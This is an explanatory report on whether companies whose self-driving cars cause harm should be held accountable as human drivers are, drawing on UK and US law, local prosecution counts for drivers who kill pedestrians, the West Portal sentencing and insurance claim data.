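# Human Accountability as the Baseline for Blame When AI Causes Harm

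## The question, and the legal ideas it needs

Accountability for harm means that whoever caused it must answer for it, through punishment, payment, the loss of a licence or a public finding of fault. An act may be illegal even if the authorities seldom punish it. For example, many drivers who kill someone through carelessness never face a charge. So a proposal to treat a machine "like a person" could mean applying the same rules to it or treating it as people are treated in practice, and the two can lead to very different results.

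The *written standard* is what the law requires of a person or firm, and the possible consequences of falling short. The *enforcement record* is what actually happens to people who cause a given kind of harm: how many face criminal charges, how many face lawsuits from the people injured, how often courts find fault, and how much money is paid. The *human baseline*, meaning the treatment of people who cause a comparable harm, can refer to either, and someone making an argument can switch between the two without anybody noticing.

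British law shows how easily this happens. Ministers must publish safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the legal benchmark for people too. The government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), places that benchmark above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or not being careful that day. The Law Commissions, Britain's official law-reform bodies, had put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All three describe how safely a car should drive, but they don't settle how often a company should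 be held accountable when its car falls short. A government could adopt the strictest standard and still enforce it as loosely as it enforces the rules on people. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) leaves the same gap when it proposes, as a matter of fairness on the road, that one code of conduct should govern human and automated drivers.

### Match, exceed or ignore

To *match* the human record is to hold firms accountable about as often, and as heavily, as people are in fact held accountable for comparable harm. The firm is usually the manufacturer of the automated system or, if a different firm runs it, the operator. Matching doesn't have to reproduce the element of chance by which one driver goes to prison and another goes unpunished. If the drivers who cause 100 similar injuries pay $1 million in total, a firm whose cars cause 100 such injuries could also pay $1 million,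 spread evenly across the injuries. Firms would also receive whatever leniency people receive.

To *exceed* the baseline is to hold machines to a stricter standard than people face in practice. A government could do that by enforcing the existing written standard every time, or by writing a stricter one. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) leans towards a stricter rule, under which carmakers in a fully driverless world would pay for crashes without any proof of carelessness. The association represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from such suits and so have an interest in the rule.

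To *ignore* the record is to hold that the treatment of human drivers has no bearing on what the makers of machines should owe. Someone who takes this view chooses a rule for its effects, such as those on safety or on whether injured people get paid, and the rule may be harsher or milder than what people face. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a similar argument from someone who wrote a book on automated driving: a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. The remark concerns crash statistics, not prosecutions, but the argument extends easily to them.

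### From a harm to a consequence

Six steps separate a harm from its consequence. Somebody has to detect the harm and connect it to a driver or a machine. Somebody has to investigate. Then a prosecutor brings a charge, or an injured person brings a claim. A court finds fault and imposes a sanction, such as a prison sentence or an award of money. Last comes collection, when the money actually arrives or the sentence actually begins. Cases drop out all along the way: a hit-and-run driver escapes, a lawyer judges an injury too small to be worth a suit, a jury sympathises with the person at the wheel, a driver who loses in court turns out to have no money. (Many civil claims also settle, which skips the finding of fault altogether.)

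The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the losses multiply.

| Step | Share of cases that go on | Harms left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 80 |
| Investigation | 50% | 40 |
| Charge or claim | 50% | 20 |
| Finding of fault | 50% | 10 |
| Sanction | 80% | 8 |
| Collection | 50% | 4 |

Each step here loses at most half of its cases, but after all the steps only four harms in 100 end in a consequence. The overall outcome can therefore be lenient even if nobody decides to be lenient.

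Now suppose that a fleet of driverless cars, with nobody in them expected to supervise, causes the same 100 harms. The cars record every collision, so investigators learn of all 100 and open a file on each, and the company can always pay. If the three steps in between stay the same, 20 harms now end in a consequence, five times as many as before, although the written standard hasn't changed. The assumption about recording is fairly realistic, because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, for example, requires a recording device in every automated car. But fewer harms might well get through the steps in between, because a software flaw is harder to prove than running a red light and a large company can afford a better defence. Either way, the same rules will probably not produce the same treatment, and anyone who wants to match the enforcement record has to say what to do about the difference.

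In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the early steps of a civil dispute into naming (realising that one has been injured), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). Their example is a shipyard worker who has asbestosis but assumes that anyone who installs insulation for ten years will be short of breath. Because he doesn't know he has been injured, he never blames the maker of the asbestos or sues. They conclude that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early. They also warn that any count of injuries depends on someone's definition of an injury, which matters here because every enforcement rate uses such a count as its denominator. Serious road crashes are unusual among disputes because victims notice injuries such as a broken leg. Failure to name the injury should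 therefore eliminate few road cases, but many more where the harm comes from bad advice that nobody ever traces.

### Who can answer when nobody was driving

Accountability comes by a criminal, a civil or an administrative route, and each has its own targets once the driver's seat is empty.

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) explains that the prosecutor must normally prove a wrongful act and a guilty mind. A car has no obvious mind that could be guilty. The paper describes three ways to deal with this, drawn from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. A court could treat the machine as the tool of the person who used it. It could hold the people who built or programmed the machine responsible for a crime they should have foreseen. Or it could treat a sufficiently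 autonomous system as an offender in its own right.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way an authorised car drives itself. This immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out, or if the person has tampered with the equipment to make the system work where it should not. Anyone who puts a car on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight can be imprisoned, for life if the car kills someone. Every authorised car must also have a company responsible for how it drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), that company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it must supply. The crime is more serious if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the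 kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. The individual the company nominated to supply information can also be guilty of the basic offence. A careless human driver who kills someone risks a conviction, while a company whose authorised car drives just as badly mostly risks an order or penalty from a regulator, unless it concealed something or prosecutors can apply an older offence such as corporate manslaughter.

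In a civil case, an injured person seeks money and needs less proof than a prosecutor does. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists compensation, deterrence and punishment among the purposes of this branch of law. When a car drives itself, the injured person may sue the manufacturer, the software developer, the fleet operator or the supplier of a part. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says Congress has passed no liability statute for such cars, so state law decides. In Britain, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car's insurer pays injured road users, and ministers can also order a company that has broken its regulatory duties to make redress. An employer may owe damages when an employee carelessly crashes a company car on company business, so the natural human baseline for a robotaxi firm may be a delivery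 company that employs its drivers rather than a private motorist.

Under the administrative route, regulators can restrict or withdraw permission to drive without any victim coming forward. For a person, that means points or a suspended licence. In Texas, the automated system is legally the "operator" of the car, but the traffic citation goes to the owner or to the company that holds the state's authorisation. The state can suspend that authorisation if a car endangers the public and the company does not fix the problem. In California, from 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a violation issues a notice to the manufacturer, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that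 fails to report puts its permit at risk, but the memo mentions no fine. After receiving a notice, the department reviews the incident and decides what correction to require, if any, an official told the Miami Herald.

Regulators can also act against a whole fleet at once. The California DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). By the end of November 2026, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). No state bars all human drivers from its freeways because a few of them drove through construction zones.

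### The rules of liability

*Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is negligent. Sartor and colleagues point out that carelessness is a mental state, which lawyers ascribe only to humans, so courts usually judge technological failures by other rules. They add that the two approaches converge once a machine replaces a person, because people then expect the machine to do the task at least as safely as the person would have.

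Under *strict liability*, whoever caused the harm pays, whether or not they were careful. A manufacturer would have to compensate a pedestrian hit by its car even if nobody could have written better software. Under a *no-fault scheme*, a fund or an insurer pays the pedestrian's hospital bill without looking for a culprit or asking whether anyone was careless.

*Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause to buyers and bystanders. A defect can take three forms, which Greenberg Traurig illustrates with automated cars. A *manufacturing defect* is an error in how the product was made, such as a bad sensor. A *design defect*, such as software that fails to predict what pedestrians will do, affects every car of that type. A *warning defect* is a missing warning, for instance about the conditions in which the system does not work.

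Lawyers generally class product liability as strict. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must prove that a defect existed at the time of sale and caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. However, *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) notes that the amount of fault product liability requires varies. In a design defect case, a court asks whether the design was unreasonably unsafe, and may consider the state of the art or whether a better alternative existed, which comes close to asking whether the engineers took reasonable care. The requirement that the defect exist at the time of sale is also hard to apply to a robotaxi, because the company may sell rides but never a car, and may change the software every few weeks.

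Two further rules determine how much each party pays. *Comparative fault* divides blame among everyone involved, including the victim, and reduces the victim's compensation by her own share. If a pedestrian with $100,000 of losses crossed against the light and a jury puts 30% of the fault on her, she recovers $70,000. *Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers. If a court blames a crash 80% on an uninsured speeding driver and 20% on the manufacturer of a driverless car that braked for no reason, an injured passenger with $100,000 of losses may collect all of it from the manufacturer, which must then try to recover $80,000 from the driver. Where this rule applies, a solvent company can end up paying for human carelessness, and its payments will then overstate its cars' share of the fault.

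### Why the road, and which harms are comparable

Driving is the best test of the three positions because people and machines do the same task under the same traffic rules, often on the same streets. There is also plenty of evidence for the human side of the comparison, because police, insurers and courts have handled enormous numbers of crashes, and injured people have been suing carmakers as well as drivers for about a century.

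The British consultation cites research, based on Waymo's data, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than would be expected with human drivers. The number of claims per mile depends on both how often the cars injure people and how often those people make a claim. The enforcement record concerns only how often injured people make a claim, and a very safe fleet could still face a claim after every injury it causes.

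Two harms are comparable here when they are alike in task, conditions, severity and degree of fault. A driverless car that strikes a pedestrian at dusk on a city street should be compared with a person driving at dusk on a city street, not with the average of all driving, motorways included. A broken wrist should be compared with other broken wrists, since deaths draw far more attention from police and lawyers. Degree of fault is the hardest to match. Drunk drivers who kill are prosecuted much more readily than sober ones who misjudge a turn. Software can't be drunk, so including drunk drivers in the baseline would make the treatment of human drivers look harsher than it is for the sort of mistake a machine makes. It partly helps to ask of each crash whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, and how far the actual driving fell short. But that test looks at each crash separately,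 and while a person's lapse at a junction is usually that person's alone, the same lapse by a driverless car may come from code that every other car in the fleet is running. The four criteria don't settle whether that makes the fault greater or only more widespread.

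## What happens to drivers who kill: the prosecution record

A driver in the United States who kills a pedestrian will probably never face a serious criminal charge, and one who was sober and stayed at the scene will very rarely go to prison. There are no national figures for either claim. State and federal justice and transport agencies told Newsday, the Long Island newspaper, that they do not track the cases prosecutors bring against drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists. The evidence therefore consists of local counts that reporters and campaigners have pieced together from police releases, court files and old news stories, and these counts do not all cover the same kind of death.

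### The local counts

The most recent American count, Streetsblog New York City's *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?*, followed up the ten crashes in January 2025 in which a driver killed a pedestrian and the police identified the driver. Seven of the ten drivers faced charges, a high share, but the main charge was always failing to yield, a city offence that carries a fine of up to $250 and up to 30 days in jail. None faced a homicide charge. Courts had decided three of the cases, with fines of $50, $200 and $250 plus community service or driver's education. Ten crashes are too few to give a reliable rate, but court figures for all of 2023 suggest that jail is unusual for this offence. Failing to yield was the top charge in 33 crashes that year, and two drivers received the 30-day sentence.

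Newsday found that 135 deaths of pedestrians and cyclists on Long Island in 2019 and 2020 led to 20 prosecutions. Twelve of the drivers had pleaded guilty and eight cases were still pending. Nineteen of the 20 cases involved charges for leaving the scene or for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, so prosecutors in two large counties apparently charged only one driver who was sober and stayed at the scene.

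The pattern was similar in Minnesota. The Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016) examined all 95 pedestrian deaths in the Twin Cities area from 2010 to 2014. Twenty-eight drivers were charged and convicted, mostly of misdemeanours (lesser crimes) such as careless driving. Fourteen spent time in a workhouse, jail or prison. Nine received more than three months, and all nine had driven drunk, fled, or, in one case, driven with a medical condition that made driving unsafe. A man who killed a wheelchair user crossing with the light got probation and a $300 fine.

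Other counts cover different groups. Greater Greater Washington's *Drivers who kill people on bikes often don't get prosecuted* goes back to 1971 and includes only cyclists' deaths for which a federal database or the press had blamed the driver. WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists* reports that a cycling campaign group took a sample of deaths and looked for felonies, the more serious class of crime. KALW's *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths* summarises a 2013 analysis by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, which separated the drivers at fault from the rest. In Halifax, Canada, student journalists at The Signal found very few charges, but all three drivers whom prosecutors charged went to prison, for six months to four years.

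| Place and period | Whom the count covers | Drivers charged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, January 2025 | 10 identified drivers who killed a pedestrian | 7 (70%), all for minor offences | Streetsblog New York City |
| Washington region, since 1971 | 32 drivers reported at fault for killing a cyclist | 15 (47%) | Greater Greater Washington |
| Twin Cities, 2010–14 | 95 pedestrian deaths | 28 (29%) | Star Tribune |
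| Philadelphia, 2017–18 | Sample of 95 deaths, including cyclists and motorcyclists | 16%, felonies only | WHYY |
| Long Island, 2019–20 | 135 pedestrian and cyclist deaths | 20 (15%) | Newsday |
| Halifax, 2018–25 | 20 pedestrian deaths | 3 (15%) | The Signal |
| Bay Area, five years to about 2013 | 238 drivers at fault, out of 434 pedestrian deaths | Fewer than half | KALW |

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

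An average of the percentages in this table would mean very little, mainly because some counts include every death, even those where the pedestrian ran into the road and no driver could have stopped. Newsday's data listed an error by the pedestrian or cyclist as a factor in 38% of crashes and conditions such as slippery pavement in another 13%. Excluding those crashes doubles the prosecution rate on Long Island to around 30%. In the Bay Area, drivers were at fault in only 55% of the deaths. Prosecutors in the Twin Cities charged 29% of all drivers. If drivers there were at fault as often as in the Bay Area, which nobody seems to have checked, prosecutors charged about half of those at fault.

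Fault is a judgement, usually made by a police officer after the main witness has died. Dorothy Hanson, aged 85, died in a hit-and-run in a Minneapolis suburb in 2010. The police concluded that the driver had room to stop but that both he and Hanson had been inattentive, and the judge assigned her part of the blame. A count that excludes every crash with some pedestrian error would exclude this one, even though a court convicted the driver of leaving the scene.

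Missing outcomes also distort the figures. The Philadelphia campaigners could find no information about charges for 46% of their cases. Among the cases with known outcomes, the felony rate was about 30%, not 16%. The district attorney's office reported that 45 people were charged with homicide by vehicle over the two years, in a city with about 100 road deaths a year. That is more than one defendant for every five deaths, but it covers all victims, including people in cars.

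Many of the people who compiled these counts also want more prosecutions. Streetsblog and the Philadelphia group campaign for safer streets, and low charging rates help their case. They would have had less reason to publish if they had found that prosecutors charged nearly every driver who killed someone. Their counts may still be right, and the newspapers, which have less of a stake, also found low rates.

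The broadest available count comes from *License to Kill*, by the nonprofit news site CalMatters, and covers California. CalMatters asked all 58 of the state's district attorneys for their vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024, and 57 supplied them. It obtained driving records for more than 2,600 of the defendants. More than 20,000 people died on California's roads over the same period, so there was roughly one such defendant for every eight deaths. The rate for deaths that somebody else caused must be higher, because the 20,000 include drivers who killed only themselves and the 2,600 exclude defendants whose records CalMatters couldn't get.

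### Drivers who flee

*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) reports from federal data that drivers who fled killed 1,669 pedestrians in the United States in 2024. That was 23.8% of all pedestrian deaths, up from 19.9% in 2019. New York's ten cases exclude fleeing drivers who have not been found, because the police had identified every driver in the sample. The Twin Cities count includes such drivers, five of whom had still not been found in 2016.

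Reliable figures on how many fleeing drivers the police catch are scarce. The National Criminal Justice Association's *Can Anything Be Done About The High Pedestrian Death Toll?* cites a Washington Post finding that Washington, D.C. had 15 fatal hit-and-runs involving pedestrians in 2024 and that prosecutors charged no one. The count of 15 may cover a longer period or a wider area, because Jackson and colleagues list only 19 pedestrian deaths in the city that year. If both counts were right, nearly four in five drivers would have fled, compared with one in four nationally.

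Hit-and-runs make up so many of the prosecutions partly because fleeing is much easier to prove than carelessness. But a driver who has been drinking may still gain by leaving. The driver who killed Hanson had drunk some alcohol that evening and came forward through a lawyer five days later, when no test could show how much. He was sentenced to 90 days in a workhouse.

### Why charges are rare

Prosecutors must prove more than the carelessness that would make a driver pay damages. Under New York law, *criminal negligence* means failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Judge Read (2008), in *People v Cabrera*, explained that the carelessness must be appreciably worse than in a civil case, and that its seriousness must be obvious to anyone with an ordinary sense of right and wrong.

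Brett Cabrera was 17 and sober when he drove into a downhill bend at 70 to 72 mph. The speed limit was 55, and a sign advised 40 for the bend. Three of his passengers died. A jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and he had served his prison sentence by the time New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the homicide counts. In the court's opinion, Judge Read distinguished between creating a risk and failing to perceive one. She cited an earlier case in which a driver hit a police car stopped in fog and was not criminally negligent, because he had only failed to see it. She contrasted this with the crime of a driver who killed a state trooper while doing 90 mph, after speeding up when his passenger warned him to slow down and passing a line of cars that the police had stopped. Read held that speeding is criminally negligent only if the driver also does something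 else blameworthy.

Prosecutors and campaigners call this the "rule of two", meaning that to convict, the state must show two traffic violations or acts of negligence, such as speeding and running a red light. No statute contains the rule, and the label simplifies what the court held. Cabrera had broken the speed limit and the conditions of his junior licence, by carrying too many teenagers and letting them ride without seat belts. The majority said these breaches had not caused the crash. Judge Graffeo, dissenting, thought the jury could infer that Cabrera was trying a racing manoeuvre, because he crossed the centre line before the bend and never braked. So the majority and Graffeo were both looking for moral blame rather than counting violations, and they disagreed about whether the evidence showed any.

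In *People v McGrantham* (2009), the New York Court of Appeals took the same approach to a driver who was not speeding. James McGrantham mistakenly drove up an exit ramp onto the Belt Parkway in Brooklyn, then tried to correct this with a slow U-turn across three lanes of traffic. A 20-year-old motorcyclist hit his door and died. The court called the U-turn unwise but not blameworthy enough for criminally negligent homicide. It dismissed that charge but let a reckless driving charge stand. (Streetsblog's account misidentifies the driver as Joseph Gentile, his lawyer, and describes an overturned conviction, though there had been no trial.) Lower courts have followed these rulings. In *People v Pino* (2018), the New York Appellate Division relied on both rulings when it found the evidence against a limousine driver too weak for criminal negligence after a crash that killed four people. It also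 dismissed the reckless driving charge.

The distinction between creating a risk and failing to perceive one matters when comparing drivers with machines. If a driverless car fails to recognise a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle, the closest human equivalent is a driver who didn't see it, and in New York that driver usually commits no homicide offence. A company that keeps its cars on the road after learning of the fault looks more like the driver who was warned and sped up.

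Other states also have gaps. In 2020 Jason Ravnsborg, then South Dakota's attorney general, killed a man walking along a rural highway. He pleaded no contest to an illegal lane change and to using a phone while driving, and served no jail time, according to the Associated Press' *South Dakota AG gets fines, no jail time in pedestrian death* (2021). The state's options for sober drivers who kill start with a $25 fine, according to SDPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster. Several state leaders objected to the light charges, but none introduced a negligent homicide bill in the next two legislative sessions.

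Even where a suitable offence exists, prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Minneapolis in 2014, a van mounted the kerb and killed a man on the pavement. The driver blamed the steering, and the county attorney said gross negligence was hard to prove without evidence of drink or drugs and without a way to rule out a mechanical fault. Juries are another obstacle. Bay Area district attorneys said they often don't file charges because no jury would convict, and one explained that jurors picture themselves behind the wheel. A California prosecutor similarly described the line between felony and misdemeanour to CalMatters in terms of how an ordinary person would react to the facts. That person would think the driving in a felony case was really dangerous, but would see a misdemeanour as something dumb that they had probably done too.

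### The West Portal case

A prosecution can overcome all of these obstacles and still end in a lenient sentence. On 16 March 2024 Mary Fong Lau, aged 78, drove an SUV at about 70 mph through West Portal, a residential part of San Francisco, and hit a bus stop. She killed Diego Cardoso de Oliveira, Matilde Ramos Pinto and their two sons, a one-year-old and a three-month-old, who were on their way to the zoo. *Driver who killed family of 4 in West Portal sentenced to probation* (Pena, 2026) reports that, according to a witness, Lau said she had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and that nobody has found a fault in the car.

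Prosecutors charged Lau with four felony counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. In January 2026 a judge refused to reduce the charges to misdemeanours, as ABC7 News' *SF judge denies reducing felony charges for 80-year-old driver* (2026) reported. In February she pleaded no contest, meaning she accepted conviction without admitting guilt. On 20 March Judge Bruce Chan sentenced her to two years of probation and 200 hours of community service. Her only jail time was the six days she had already served. The probation department had recommended 400 hours of service and a year of home detention, according to a statement by the families quoted by KQED (2026).

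Reports differ on the rest of the sentence. KQED reported that Lau lost her licence for at least three years and that the judge would later decide how much she must pay victims in restitution, between $67,000 and nearly $300,000. Axios' *Driver sentenced in West Portal crash that killed family of four* reported that she was ordered to pay $67,400 and lost her licence only for the length of her probation. KQED is more likely to be right about the licence, because Pena also gives three years and California law requires that period after a felony conviction for vehicular manslaughter.

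Chan cited Lau's age, her remorse, her clean record and the fact that she had not been texting or under the influence. He also argued that jail would put her safety at risk. Streetsblog San Francisco's *S.F. Judge Decides Utterly Reckless Driving is Not a Serious Crime* (2026) quotes the San Francisco Chronicle's coverage for a further reason, that Lau's husband had died in a car crash many years earlier. Before the sentencing, the Stanford criminal law professor Robert Weisberg said in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Why is the driver in fatal West Portal crash likely to avoid* (2026) that probation without strict conditions would be "close to zero punishment". He would have expected a short jail term, strict probation, or both.

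### Leniency and the families' objection

The case for leniency starts from the lack of intent. Lau did not mean to hurt anyone, and if she confused the pedals, she did not choose to speed either. William Kephart, a lawyer who has defended drivers in a dozen fatal crashes on Long Island, told Newsday that tougher laws would turn everyday people who have a lapse of judgement into criminals. When Minnesota legislators considered a stiffer penalty for careless driving that causes serious injury, state senator Scott Newman argued that "all of us would be criminals" if ordinary negligence were a crime.

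The threat of prison would also do little to prevent crashes like this one. It can influence a choice, such as whether to drive home after drinking, but nobody chooses to press the wrong pedal. Keeping Lau off the road would protect the public from her without a prison sentence, and her lawyer said she did not intend to drive again.

The families called the sentence an outrage. Their lawyer pointed out that 200 hours of community service is about five weeks of work, for four lives. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, accepted that the crash was unintentional but argued that age should not excuse a driver from accountability and that a sentence should send a message to other drivers. She also objected to the no-contest plea because it let Lau avoid acknowledging guilt. Parts of this objection don't depend on deterrence, since a family may want a court to state publicly that somebody did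 wrong even if that doesn't prevent another death.

How much deterrence matters here depends on what Lau did. Jenkins had alleged excessive speed that could foreseeably kill, while the defence blamed a pedal error. Because of the plea, no trial tested either account. If Jenkins was right, a light sentence gives up some deterrence, because speeding is usually a choice. New York courts also give up some deterrence when they excuse sober drivers who only speed, since some of those drivers were not suffering a momentary lapse.

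Leniency is also harder to defend when the state doesn't reliably take away licences. Of the 2,600 California defendants whose records CalMatters obtained, nearly 40% held a valid licence, and nearly 400 had received a ticket or been in another crash since the fatal one. Licence loss is not mandatory after most misdemeanour convictions for vehicular manslaughter, and CalMatters (2025) found nearly 200 drivers with such a conviction, a valid licence and no suspension on record. CalMatters later found that courts had failed to report hundreds of manslaughter convictions to the Department of Motor Vehicles over five years, so drivers who should have lost their licences kept them. Campaigners in the West Portal case wanted a permanent ban for Lau, but a department spokesman has said California has no process for revoking a licence permanently.

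By June 2026, California's legislature was considering longer sentences for some repeat drunk drivers. It had already dropped a plan to classify vehicular manslaughter as a violent felony, which would have kept convicted drivers in prison longer, according to a bill summary from Assemblymember Petrie-Norris's office (2026). In New York, bills to end the rule of two have not reached a full vote in the state Senate in recent sessions.

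### Using the record as a baseline

A fair comparison with software should exclude drivers who were drunk or fled. Without them, almost no serious criminal cases remain on Long Island or in the Twin Cities. Two newspapers found this independently in different years, and New York's case law explains why. The headline charging rates of 15% or 30% are therefore too high a baseline for an ordinary driving mistake.

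Matching this record literally for companies would give strange results. In the New York sample, seven drivers in ten faced charges, and the three fines known so far average $167. At that rate, a company whose cars killed 100 pedestrians in similar circumstances would pay less than $12,000 in fines. A person who pays such a fine also has to appear in court, do community service and live with having killed somebody. A large company would hardly notice the money, so equal fines would not be equal treatment in any sense that most people care about. Families of the dead can recover far larger sums through separate civil claims.

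The counts cover only deaths, and just 95 of the 3,069 pedestrian crashes in the Twin Cities were fatal. They also can't show how many of the uncharged drivers deserved a charge, since no court examined most of those cases. The treatment of drivers varies even between neighbouring jurisdictions. Greater Greater Washington found that courts in Montgomery County, Maryland, convicted drivers in eight of nine cyclists' deaths for which the authorities blamed the driver, while prosecutors in the District of Columbia brought charges in two of ten. The site suspects that Maryland had more drunk and fleeing drivers. If that does not explain the difference, a company whose cars drive in both places would have two human baselines to match.

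## What injured people recover from human drivers

Drivers who injure somebody are far more likely to face a claim for money than a prosecution, and their insurer usually handles it. The injured person, or her lawyer, sends the insurer her medical bills and proof of lost wages. The insurer decides whether its customer was at fault and makes an offer, normally no higher than the *policy limit*, the most the policy pays for one person's injuries. If she accepts, she gives up the right to sue. If she refuses, she can sue the driver, though few of these suits reach trial. Anything a court awards above the limit has to come from the driver's own savings, wages or property. (In states with no-fault insurance, her own insurer pays first, up to a set amount.)

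### Who makes a claim

The classic evidence on how often injured people make liability claims comes from *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), a study by the research institute RAND. Its 1989 survey covered nonfatal injuries of all kinds from the previous year. Only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim. Crash victims claimed more often than others because they were more likely to be badly hurt and to blame somebody else.

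For crashes alone, a common estimate is that 55% of injured people make a claim. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* uses this figure (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency), but it comes from research published in 1991. Many of the remaining 45% have nobody to claim against, because about a third of crashes involve only one vehicle, as when a driver hits a tree.

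Even the number of injured people is uncertain. NHTSA's crash data suggest that 4.5 million people were hurt in 2019, but Blincoe and colleagues estimate from insurance records that motor insurers compensated about 5.7 million injury claims in 2018. Some of the extra claims may be for minor injuries that the crash data miss, and some are probably fraudulent. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that fraudulent and inflated claims account for about 10% of the money insurers pay for injuries.

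Lawyers also decide which claims go ahead. The law review site Jotwell describes a recent follow-up to the RAND survey, covering illnesses as well as injuries. In it, lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than double the rate thirty years earlier. The usual reasons were the cost of a suit and the low chance of recovering anything. Injury lawyers typically earn a share of what the client recovers, so a careless driver with no money and little insurance may never be sued. A large company that injured the same person would be a much more attractive defendant.

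### What insurers pay

The best recent figures on payments are in the Insurance Research Council's *Auto Injury Insurance Claims* (2026). The council, which insurers fund, collected 7.4 million injury claims from nine insurers with about 43% of the American market for private car insurance. All the claims closed with a payment between mid-2017 and mid-2022, so the data exclude refused claims. According to the council's press release (2026), the average payment from an at-fault driver's injury cover rose from about $14,000 in 2017 to more than $20,000 in 2022. Claimants received $2.00 for every dollar of medical bills. The amount beyond those bills has to cover lost wages as well as pain, so it may not be generous.

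The share of claimants who sued rose from 10% to 18% over the same five years. Most lawsuits still settle before trial, because trials are expensive for both sides and an experienced insurer can guess roughly what a jury would award.

Settlements are usually confidential, so an injured person can't easily find out what a claim like hers is worth. Many law firms publish averages, and Streetsblog NYC's *What is the Life of a Dead Pedestrian Worth?* reproduces a set from a firm in St Louis. Such averages are a poor guide because a firm chooses which cases to accept and which results to advertise, and one very large settlement can raise the average for a hundred small ones. The insurers' records avoid this problem, although the council has its own reasons to emphasise some findings over others.

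One such finding is that people with lawyers kept $1.40 per dollar of medical bills after legal fees, which the council assumes to be a third of the settlement, while people without lawyers kept $1.80. Those with lawyers also waited a median of nearly 440 days, more than twice as long. But the figures imply that insurers paid them $2.10 before fees, so lawyers apparently did get more out of insurers, but their fees were larger than the increase. The comparison is also unfair to lawyers if, as seems likely, people hire them for the harder cases. Someone with $200,000 of medical bills and a claim against a driver with $50,000 of cover will recover little per dollar of bills, with or without a lawyer.

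### Drivers with too little insurance

Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to buy liability insurance, but 15.4% of American drivers had none in 2023, according to the Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*. The rate ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Another 18.0% were underinsured, meaning that the injuries they caused cost more than their policy limit. The Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S.* (2025) reports that the combined rate, one driver in three, was ten percentage points higher than in 2017.

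Whether a driver is underinsured depends on the victim's injuries as well as the policy. A limit of $30,000 may be ample for a broken wrist but would not pay for the first week of treatment for some spinal injuries. The same limit also covers less treatment as medical costs rise, and the council attributes the recent increase in underinsurance to rising claims.

People can buy cover against uninsured and underinsured drivers, which also pays after a hit-and-run, when there is no known driver to claim against. Blincoe and colleagues report that 86.7% of people who bought personal liability insurance in 2018 had uninsured-motorist cover. An injured person with this cover recovers some money, but from a policy she paid for herself, so the payment does not hold the other driver accountable.

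### Small injuries and grave ones

*Choice in Auto Insurance* (2003), a report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cites a 1991 RAND study in which people with economic losses (medical bills and lost wages) of $500 to $1,000 recovered an average of 250% of those losses. Those who lost $25,000 to $100,000 recovered 56%, and those who lost more than $100,000 recovered 9%. These figures are before lawyers' fees, and $100,000 then was worth more than $200,000 in 2019.

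Small claims do well partly because of how insurers and lawyers price pain. Nobody can measure pain objectively, so the rule of thumb was to award two or three times the medical bills and lost wages. This rewards people for running up bills. RAND estimated in 1995 that 35% to 42% of the medical costs claimed after car crashes were excessive. Excess costs include those from staged accidents and invented injuries as well as padded treatment for real ones, according to RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?* An insurer may still pay a doubtful $3,000 claim because fighting it would cost more. Some of what looks like overpayment is legitimate, though, because a person with $800 of bills and a month of neck pain has lost more than $800.

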